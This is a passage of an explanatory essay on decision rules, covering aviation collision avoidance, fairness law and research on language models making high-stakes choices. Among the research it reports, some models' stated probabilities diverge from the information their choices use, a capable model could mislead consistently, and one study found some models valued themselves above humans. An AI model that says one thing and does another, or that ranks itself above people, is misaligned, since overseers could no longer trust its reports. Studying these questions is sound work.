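| ACAS Xr on the helicopter | Risk of a near-collision more than 50% lower |
| Detailed spoken traffic alerts on the jet | First alert 59 seconds before the collision |

Like the infinite penalty on a repeat reversal, the altitude limit blocks advice however likely a collision is. It overrides the table, so optimising the table cannot correct it. Some limit makes sense, because advice to descend close to the ground could itself cause a crash, and a false alarm during a landing is worse than one at cruising height. But the original reason for this limit has weakened, and the simulation suggests that the limit now blocks too much useful advice.

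The NTSB did not blame the collision mainly on the alerting system. A helicopter flying the published route along the river's east bank at the highest permitted altitude would pass only about 75 feet below aircraft on the approach the jet was using. The NTSB says in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but did not analyse them properly or act in time. The Army also failed to notice that its helicopters often flew above the route's altitude limit.

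### Rollout and reform

Standards bodies completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but as of January 2026 no aircraft had an operational system. European regulators accepted the standard only in March 2025, and before then Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they couldn't certify for European airspace. No rule requires airlines to switch from TCAS. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones indefinitely. The standard for ACAS Xr is still a draft.

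The expected benefit has also changed. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 percent over TCAS and reduced alerts by 65 percent. The safety gain is much smaller than the 59 percent cut in risk that Holland and colleagues reported in 2013, though the alert figure is similar. The earlier estimate was not necessarily wrong, since the system and the simulated encounters may both have changed between the studies, but the difference suggests that an airline should not rely on the 2013 figure.

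The NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and that existing ones be retrofitted with it. It asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give advice at lower altitudes and, if so, to require that change. It also recommended ACAS Xr for all helicopters in the busiest airspace around major airports, once the standard is ready.

The FAA had already removed the stretch of helicopter route near the airport in March 2025. It also banned the use of two runways there during certain helicopter operations.

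Congress has focused on a different technology, ADS-B. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position using ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which receives those broadcasts and can show pilots where other aircraft are. The Senate's ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In. The House passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act. The NTSB analysed an early version of the House bill and objected that this version left the requirement for ACAS X to a committee of industry and labour representatives. The bill ordered an evaluation of the altitude limits but did not directly require a retrofit if the evaluation supported lower limits.

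By late July 2026, Congress had gone into recess without a final bill. The NTSB's chairwoman said the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious safety gaps behind the collision (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy*). In November, lawmakers agreed to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft but were still negotiating over military ones (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*).

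Congressional negotiators reached a final deal on December 7. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that the deal requires ADS-B In by 2031 and includes military aviation reforms and reviews of helicopter routes. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that military aircraft would have to carry the equipment in crowded airspace except on high-security missions, and that Congress still had to vote on the bill. An ADS-B In display would have given the jet's crew more time to find the helicopter, but it does not issue resolution advisories, so the pilots would still have had to work out how to avoid the helicopter.

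## Legal and ethical limits on decisions about people

Bail, credit and welfare systems often help some people by harming others, and those harmed may have a fair complaint even when the total outcome is the best possible. By contrast, passengers have little reason to object when collision avoidance software minimises total risk, because it protects everyone on board.

Suppose a ride-hailing company uses a program that suspends drivers it suspects of fraud. The program saves each of a million passengers 10 cents a year, but one innocent driver loses $20,000 in earnings. The passengers save $100,000 in total, so the combined gain exceeds the driver's loss. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that adding up gains and losses this way treats many people as if they were one. A single person might accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but the driver gets nothing in return. The passengers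 could repay the $20,000 and still come out ahead, which is a reason to compensate the driver.

The economist John Harsanyi defended the use of total welfare to judge rules by asking which rule people would choose if they didn't know whose place they would have. If fraud lowers every driver's pay and each driver faces the same small risk of wrongful suspension, all of them may prefer to have a program that suspends drivers for suspected fraud. The defence is weaker if the mistakes fall mostly on one group, such as drivers rated low for their accents, because those drivers know in advance that the rule is bad for them.

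### Costs and constraints

A company that uses an automated system to suspend drivers could protect them by adding a loss for each wrongful suspension to the system's utility function, but a large enough saving would still outweigh that loss. A constraint instead rules out some actions whatever the benefit. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are constraints of this kind, which limit how people may pursue their goals, rather than goals to be traded off.

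Every suspension carries some chance of error, so a ban on suspending innocent drivers would rule out all suspensions. Workable constraints therefore usually require a procedure, such as a hearing before any permanent suspension, or limit the error rate.

A limit on errors has a price in lost utility. Suppose that accepting *x* wrongful suspensions a month lets the company prevent fraud worth 40√*x*, in thousands of dollars, and that each one costs a driver 1 in lost pay. The total utility is 40√*x* − *x*, which peaks at 400 when *x* is 400. If a regulator allows only 100 wrongful suspensions, utility falls to 300. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ measures what the limit costs at the margin:

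L(*x*, λ) = 40√*x* − *x* − λ(*x* − 100)

At the best permitted point, the slope of L with respect to *x* is zero, so 20/√*x* − 1 − λ = 0. With *x* at 100, λ is 1, so allowing one more wrongful suspension would add about $1,000 to total utility. A company with no limit would also stop at 100 if it counted each wrongful suspension as a loss of 2 instead of 1. A limit of 500 would not bind, so λ would be 0.

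A limit on wrongful suspensions and a loss assigned to each one lead to different decisions when circumstances change. If fraud doubles, so that the first term becomes 80√*x*, a company that counts each wrongful suspension as a loss of 2 will accept 400 of them. Under the limit, the number stays at 100 and λ rises to 3, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much drivers matter.

The price is still worth calculating. If λ is 1 in one city and 3 in another, moving one permitted error from the first city to the second would add about $2,000 to the total without increasing the number of wrongful suspensions. Drivers in the second city might reasonably object.

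### Two kinds of equal treatment

A regulator may also want to limit how unevenly errors fall on different groups. Suppose a court uses a risk score to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again. One fairness criterion, *equal error rates*, requires that in each group the score flag the same share of the people who will be rearrested, and the same share of those who won't. Another, *equal predictive value*, requires that flagged defendants have the same chance of rearrest in each group.

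In this example, the score meets the first criterion. It flags 80 percent of those who will be rearrested and 20 percent of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flagged people who are rearrested | 80% | 50% |

The score fails the second criterion because the groups have different *base rates*, the shares who are rearrested. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of future arrestees that the score flags, *f* the share of other people that it flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who are rearrested. Then

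*v*/(1 − *v*) = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *s*/*f*

Suppose a court's risk score flags the same share of future arrestees in two groups, and the same share of everyone else. If the groups have different rearrest rates, the share of flagged people who are rearrested must also differ, unless the score catches no future arrestees or never flags anyone who won't be rearrested. To raise that share to 80 percent in group B while still catching 160 future arrestees, the court could flag only 40 of the others. That is 5 percent of them, compared with 20 percent in group A.

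This conflict was behind a dispute about COMPAS, a score used in US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of White defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that the score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. The first comparison matters most to defendants who won't reoffend, while a judge interpreting a score needs the second. Neither comparison shows whether the base rates are right, since heavier policing of a neighbourhood also produces more arrests.

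Wilms and Heitz studied the best possible trade-offs between performance and fairness in decision rules. They measured performance by the decision-maker's expected utility, and fairness by a single score comparing how well off the groups are on average. A rule is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other rule does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. They proved that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to each group's probabilities, and that the thresholds may differ between groups.

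Some of these rules are hard to defend. In their treatment example with two artificial groups, the best rule changes as the required level of equality rises, until it treats everyone in the better-off group, including people whom treatment harms. Beyond that point, it denies treatment to those in that group who are most likely to need it. The gap narrows partly because the better-off group becomes worse off. Their theorem also covers scores based only on how the worse-off group fares, and harm to the better-off group would not raise such a score.

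Removing group membership from the data doesn't necessarily prevent group-specific thresholds. When Wilms and Heitz ran an existing fairness algorithm on US income data, it approximated a different threshold for each group without seeing anyone's group, because it could infer enough from other features. A court that forbids separate thresholds would therefore have to examine a system's decisions as well as its inputs. The frontier could also help a court judge whether a lender could have done equally well with less inequality. But the theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply if a court wants equality in both kinds of error.

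### What the law requires

Many legal rules on automated decisions constrain procedure. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the article as applying to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

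European regulators say human involvement must be more than a token review. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the Dutch authority proposed in 2025 that reviewers have real authority to overrule the program and use it when warranted. Under an expected-loss calculation, a review is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the resources it takes, but a person with a right to human intervention can demand one regardless.

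In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The SCHUFA ruling closed a gap that let credit bureaus argue that they only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the authority or court, which then decides what to disclose.

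The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the rule. Since February 5, 2026, organisations there may automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. Huq argues that public authorities still have a common-law duty to make reasonable inquiries, which should cover whether the software is reliable and suitable for the task. But a court would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made.

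### Uber's suspended drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the violations but appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

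CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case. It says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations involved no human intervention and significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

Uber disputes part of this. According to a Reuters report published by Euronext, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number could be relevant to the size of the fine, but it doesn't determine whether Uber broke the law. Article 22 protects each driver separately, so an unlawful decision isn't justified because the company made few of them. The figure also excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud.

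### The South African grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults with almost no income. In 2022 the government limited applications to an online system that checked bank accounts and official databases. The bank check overrode the databases if they disagreed. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the system could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for someone else. A person with no income who received R700 to pay for a neighbour's shopping could therefore appear to exceed the later income limit of R624.

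Between March and April 2022, applications to the scheme fell from over 15.8 million to about 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). These figures don't isolate the effect of automation, because the government lowered the income limit at the same time.

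In January 2025 the court found several of the regulations unconstitutional. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken, adds that the court criticised outdated databases and required appeals to allow new evidence.

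The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the state's lawyer defended the online system as the only practical way to handle about 15 million people, and warned that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". The lawyer accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude applicants but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. Appeals are a weak safeguard if they consider only the original application, and the government had conceded in the High Court that they did. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the applicants' claims that the databases had a 33 percent error rate and that 99 percent of appeals failed.

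If the first claim means that a third of the people the databases flagged were eligible, automatic refusal is hard to defend even on expected utility. Refusal does more expected harm than payment if refusing an eligible person is more than about twice as bad as paying an ineligible one, as it surely is when the eligible person may go hungry without the money.

The case also shows that a right can fall between an absolute constraint and an ordinary cost. South Africa's constitution lets the government phase in access to social assistance, so cost can justify some delay. The Treasury argued that the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. That estimate matters for how quickly to raise the grant, but much less for whether a rejected applicant may submit a bank statement showing that a deposit was a loan.

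Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had not ruled as of November 25, 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant. The government has extended it until March 2028, but its plans for a permanent replacement are on hold until the court rules.

### Whether a calculation is a reason

An expected-utility calculation seems like a good explanation because it records how the program chose. Suppose a lender considers a default nine times as bad as losing a good customer, so it refuses applicants whose probability of default is above 0.1. It tells one applicant that the estimate was 0.12. The applicant can dispute the nine-to-one weighting and check the record behind the estimate. If the record includes a debt the applicant has already repaid, and correcting it lowers the estimate to 0.08, the lender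 should approve the loan. A loan officer who refused on instinct and made up a reason afterwards would give the applicant much less to check or dispute.

An estimate of 0.12 doesn't by itself explain why the applicant received it. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice said that providing a complex formula would not be enough, and suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Telling the applicant how repaying the debt would have changed the result is an explanation of this kind.

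A deeper objection is that an accurate probability may still be the wrong kind of reason for a decision. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, so each has a 0.501 probability of having entered without paying. If a court considered charging someone who had paid as bad as excusing someone who hadn't, minimising expected loss would mean ordering all 1,000 to pay, including the 499 who already had. Most people would find this unjust, although they might accept the word of a guard who saw someone climb the fence.

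If the person had bought a ticket, the guard would probably have reported something else, but the attendance figures would have been the same. This is what distinguishes the two kinds of evidence, rather than certainty, since the guard could also be wrong. Similarly, a missed payment usually depends on something the applicant did, while a high default rate in the applicant's postcode does not. A lender can use both in its calculation, but the postcode gives the applicant little reason to accept the refusal and no practical way to change it.

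The calculation therefore justifies the rule better than it justifies applying the rule to a particular person. The lender can defend the 0.1 threshold to the public by pointing to its losses. It also owes the applicant a decision based on accurate information, an explanation of how that information affected the result and a chance to correct it. If the model is too complicated to explain, the lender may have to use a simpler one, even if that raises its expected loss.

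### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics doubt that better explanations would be enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and base decisions about them on those predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight important applications to study closely. They argue that such systems don't deliver the accuracy, efficiency and fairness usually claimed for them.

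"Against Predictive Optimization" objects to systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future outcomes. It argues that an accurate prediction may not identify whom an intervention would help, the target may be a poor proxy, the population may change, and people may adapt to the rule. It also argues that social outcomes are hard to predict, that technical corrections can't fully resolve differences in performance between groups, and that people often have no workable way to contest a decision. The paper found that these problems applied to all eight cases it examined and were hard to remove by redesigning the systems. It concludes that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

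Some life outcomes are hard to predict even with detailed data. In a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives had turned out by age 15, using thousands of facts about each family. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables. This result doesn't apply to every decision, because a lender may be able to predict next year's repayments much better than anyone can predict a child's school grades.

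The main reply is that human decisions must pass the same tests. A judge who sets bail also predicts behaviour, often from the same file, and defendants can't inspect the judge's intuition. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial in New York City by about a quarter without jailing more people. They had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved after release, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In the Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment, by contrast, the results favoured the judge's decisions over automatically following the tool's recommendations.

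Removing a flawed program does not guarantee sound decisions, because the judge who replaces it may also be flawed. The program's use still has to be justified. A model shared across courts can repeat the same mistake in every courtroom. At a hearing, a defendant can also raise a fact that the model has no input for, although this helps only if the judge listens. Applying the same tests to judges and programs means comparing how well people can challenge their decisions, as well as their error rates.

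The comparison should also include options that don't require a prediction about each person. A college with too few scholarships could hold a lottery among students who meet a basic standard. South Africa's grant had no means test when it began in 2020. Dropping the test again would avoid misreading bank deposits, but more money would go to people who don't need it. The critics' definition also leaves out some harmful automation. The grant system checked past deposits and didn't use machine learning to predict anyone's future, but it could still refuse people who were entitled to help.

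## Language models as decision-makers

The South African grant system could count a loan as income because it had only the deposit record. A language model could also read the applicant's letter explaining where the money came from. Such models can take in whatever people write about a case, including facts that no designer thought to list. But a model that reads a file and outputs "pay" or "refuse" may contain no explicit probability that the applicant is eligible, and no loss for refusing an eligible applicant.

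If a hospital replaced its sepsis alarm with a language model that reads the notes and answers "treat" or "wait", the model would still trade missed cases against needless treatments, but nobody could look up the rate at which it does so. Researchers have to infer the rate from the model's answers, usually by asking for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. They call the stated probability the model's *belief*, meaning only the number it outputs.

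### Principles instead of a loss table

Developers now describe the behaviour they want largely in written principles. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises OpenAI's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

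Unlike a loss table, principles apply to situations nobody foresaw, and anyone can read and dispute them. Firm boundaries also work like the legal constraints on suspending drivers. However, a principle such as minimising harm doesn't specify how many needless treatments to accept to catch one infection. Two models could both follow it even if one treats at an infection probability of 0.05 and the other at 0.3. A hospital that cares about the difference has to state in the instructions how many needless treatments it will accept per infection caught, and check that the model's choices reflect that number.

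### Separating bad estimates from bad choices

Suppose the hospital tells the model that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, and the model still chooses badly. It may have estimated the probabilities wrongly, or it may have misapplied the losses to good estimates. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split regret into these two parts. Let *p* be the true probability, *q* the probability the model states, and L(*a*, *p*) the expected loss of action *a* when the probability is *p*. Then

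total regret = L(chosen action, *p*) − L(best action, *p*)

belief loss = L(action implied by *q*, *p*) − L(best action, *p*)

optimisation residual = L(chosen action, *p*) − L(action implied by *q*, *p*)

The action implied by *q* is the one that would be best if *q* were correct. The belief loss and the residual add up to the total regret. For a patient whose true probability of sepsis is 0.2, waiting has an expected loss 1.0 higher than treating.

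| Stated probability | Model's choice | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Wait | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | Wait | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | Treat | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the two errors cancel. A negative residual may mean that the model based its choice on a different probability from the one it stated.

Measuring how well a model estimates probabilities and how well it acts on them requires problems with known probabilities. Sun and colleagues gave models a list of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The chance of the outcome depended only on how many features were present. For a new case, the researchers asked for a probability and, in separate prompts, for a decision under each of nine loss tables, with decision thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

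GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had zero regret at every threshold with one feature or none, if they could reason, meaning that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. With five features they made errors. The table gives their average regret as a percentage of the largest possible regret.

| Model and reasoning setting | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
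|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 9.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

GPT-5.5 estimated probabilities about equally well with and without reasoning, but it applied the losses less reliably without reasoning. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities, it reliably chose the best action with reasoning and did so 87 to 90 percent of the time without reasoning.

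Even the remaining belief loss may not reflect poor arithmetic. Suppose a new case has two of the five features. The list contains 50 past cases with two features, but only about five with the same two. Because only the number of features matters in this benchmark, the correct estimate uses all 50. The prompt omits this rule, and the models seem to have relied mostly on exact matches. When Sun and colleagues used the outcomes of exact matches as the standard instead, the regret of GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 2.1 percent to about zero. This makes the error more understandable, but five cases are still a weak basis for a probability, and a statistician would probably have used similar cases too.

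### Whether stated beliefs guide choices

The regret split assumes that a model acts on the probability it states. But if a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of sepsis and treats half of them, and sepsis turns out to be far more common in the treated half, then its choices reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test that requires no assumptions about the model's utilities. A second test checks whether choices shift towards the actions that are better for people with a disease as the stated probability of that disease rises.

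All 16 combinations of four models and four diagnosis tasks failed the first test, though often narrowly. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability improved predictions of who had the disease by about 5 percent on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15 percent for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. Only one combination clearly failed the second test. Passing both tests would not prove that a model states its probabilities honestly, because a capable enough model could mislead consistently.

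In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number per case could predict a model's answers to many different questions. They asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models, one inferred number predicted the other answers well, ranking 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly. In the best models, the probability the model gave when asked directly had over 90 percent of that predictive power. The probability at which weaker models chose to act changed with the prompt's wording and was often higher when the prompt described the action as a bet, a problem the strongest models largely avoided.

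Small models are much less consistent. In one problem from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a college can offer a struggling student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a dropout that support would have prevented costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 0.09. A model is inconsistent if it gives a probability of 0.3 and then withholds support. Six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, tested on 20 subjects, were inconsistent in this way in a quarter to a half of decisions when prompted for a direct answer. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities they gave by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation, even though the evidence was the same.

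The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the actions those probabilities implied. This reduced contradictions for every model. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, but least well to unfamiliar descriptions of the payoffs. When training left out a whole type of description, such as bets, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of decisions. Training models to write out the calculation worked better on familiar descriptions, where three of the larger models erred less than 2 percent of the time. But on unfamiliar types, three of the six models did worse than their untrained versions did when prompted to reason. They seem to have learned particular formats as well as the general rule.

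A model can also be consistent within one conversation and reach a different answer in the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A patient could therefore get different treatment because of chance differences in wording. A hospital could average several runs, but this would take more computing.

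### Finding and changing the trade-off

A model's utilities are hard to estimate from its choices alone. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found that a realistic number of choices can show how closely an agent maximizes expected utility, but gives only weak evidence for separating its probabilities from its utilities. Using the model's stated probabilities as well makes its utilities easier to estimate.

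*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated utilities in this way from medical decisions in which models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. The estimated costs accounted for 61 to 82 percent of each model's choices. The costs that models gave when asked directly accounted for only 24 to 60 percent, so asking a model about its priorities is a poor way to discover them. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the choices usually moved in the right direction, but many fell short or overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way.

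A later study, *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the unstated trade-off can matter. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on written medical cases. It identified only 48 percent of emergencies and sent about 10 percent of other patients to an emergency department. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues investigated whether a lack of medical knowledge caused these errors. The original service was no longer available, so they tested GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used, and several other models.

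In the main analysis, the models' stated probabilities ranked the cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it identified rose by roughly 50 percent, without more needless referrals. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in how the models weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals, rather than in their medical knowledge. This weighting doesn't explain everything, because ChatGPT Health found fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms.

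The evidence is also weaker than the sample size suggests, because the 64 emergencies in the main analysis were apparently 16 variants each of only four written cases. A larger set of 640 included cases where doctors agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure whether that meant the emergency department. In that set, the same instructions raised the share that GPT-5-mini identified by roughly 30 percent, with slightly more needless referrals.

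Yamin and colleagues also measured the default trade-offs of six models at three reasoning levels each. All the defaults favoured safety, but by very different amounts, and they changed with the reasoning level. A hospital that upgraded its model, or reduced reasoning to save money, could unintentionally change its treatment threshold.

Stating the trade-off helped some models more than others. The stated ratios ranged from 1 to 100 up to 100 to 1, and GPT-5.4 followed them closely over most of that range. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but by less than instructed, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their decisions when run without reasoning. A weak response to extreme ratios may be a useful safeguard, since few hospitals could justify treating a needless referral as 100 times worse than a missed emergency. A hospital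 with a more ordinary ratio still needs to check how closely its model follows that ratio.

### Overestimating success

An agent that decides whether to attempt a task needs an estimate of its own ability. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts that paid $1 for solving a coding task and cost $1 for failing. A model should accept if its chance of success is above 0.5. If it states a probability of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.4, it will accept an offer that seems worth 60 cents but loses 20 cents on average.

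The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve about half, and every model overestimated its chances. The models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly rational given their own estimates, so most of the loss came from overconfidence. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and saw the results of the earlier ones it had accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of them, and its profits rose, mainly because it became more cautious rather than better at predicting which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its average profit stayed near zero.

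In a separate test on longer software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An agent that asks for help only when its stated confidence is low will therefore ask too rarely. Developers can reduce this problem by recording how often the agent succeeds at each type of task and using those rates to decide when it should ask.

### The claim of coherent values

The medical studies examine how a model weighs two errors in one task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly in *Utility Engineering* that language models develop coherent values of their own as they get larger. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to every outcome. In the largest models, fewer than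 1 percent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with 25 percent if choices were random. They also report that some models valued themselves above humans.

The consistency seems real. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back. The main objection, reflected in the paper's title, is that preferences in a questionnaire may not motivate behaviour elsewhere. The medical results give this some support, since the costs that models stated were a poor guide to their decisions. The questionnaire also required an answer of "A" or "B", so a model couldn't decline to compare two outcomes.

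Calculating expected utility also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just a consistent ranking. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are consistent when they estimate these differences for a person. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one jacket and $50 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $20 to swap the first for the second. The researchers concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. They tested judgments about people, not the models' own preferences, but the result is a reason for caution when using a language model to fill in a loss table.

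### Choosing directly or supplying a calculation

A hospital could use a language model in two ways when deciding whether to treat a patient for sepsis. The model could read the patient's notes and the hospital's priorities and make that decision. Or it could read the notes and give only the probability of sepsis, which ordinary software would compare with a threshold.

With the second design, the hospital can change the trade-off by moving the threshold, which is 0.1 under the 9-to-1 losses. It can also correct for poor calibration, which Yamin and colleagues found in most of the models they tested on triage. If 10% of patients with a stated probability of 0.3 have sepsis, the threshold should be 0.3. The hospital can find the right threshold from a modest sample of its own reviewed cases, and will need to update it if the relationship between stated probabilities and actual sepsis rates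 changes.

The calculation should take place outside the model. In the study of medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues also gave models the correct probability and let them choose. The models chose more consistently, but they also acted as if deferring carried a larger penalty than before. A fixed threshold would have kept the trade-off the same when the estimate improved.

The two designs also call for different training. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a weather-warning task. Rewarding accurate probabilities reduced belief loss by 12.5 points, where 100 points is the largest possible regret, but total regret fell by only 2.4 points when the model chose directly. Regret would have fallen by the full 12.5 points if software had made the choices from those probabilities.

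Rewarding good decisions instead reduced total regret by 18.4 points and belief loss by only 2.0. When the same model had to state a probability before choosing, its regret fell by only 3.2 points, so it had apparently learned a shortcut to the right action. In a separate test, the benefits carried over to thresholds the model had not trained on, so the shortcut was fairly general. Still, a hospital that wants to inspect the model's probabilities should train it to state them accurately.

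The calculation's main weakness is that it can use only the actions and outcomes on its list. If a note says that a dying patient has refused antibiotics, a model that chooses directly could take this into account, while software that receives only a probability of sepsis would still raise the alarm. The stated probability may also leave out some information that would have influenced the model's own choice, though this loss was small for stronger models.

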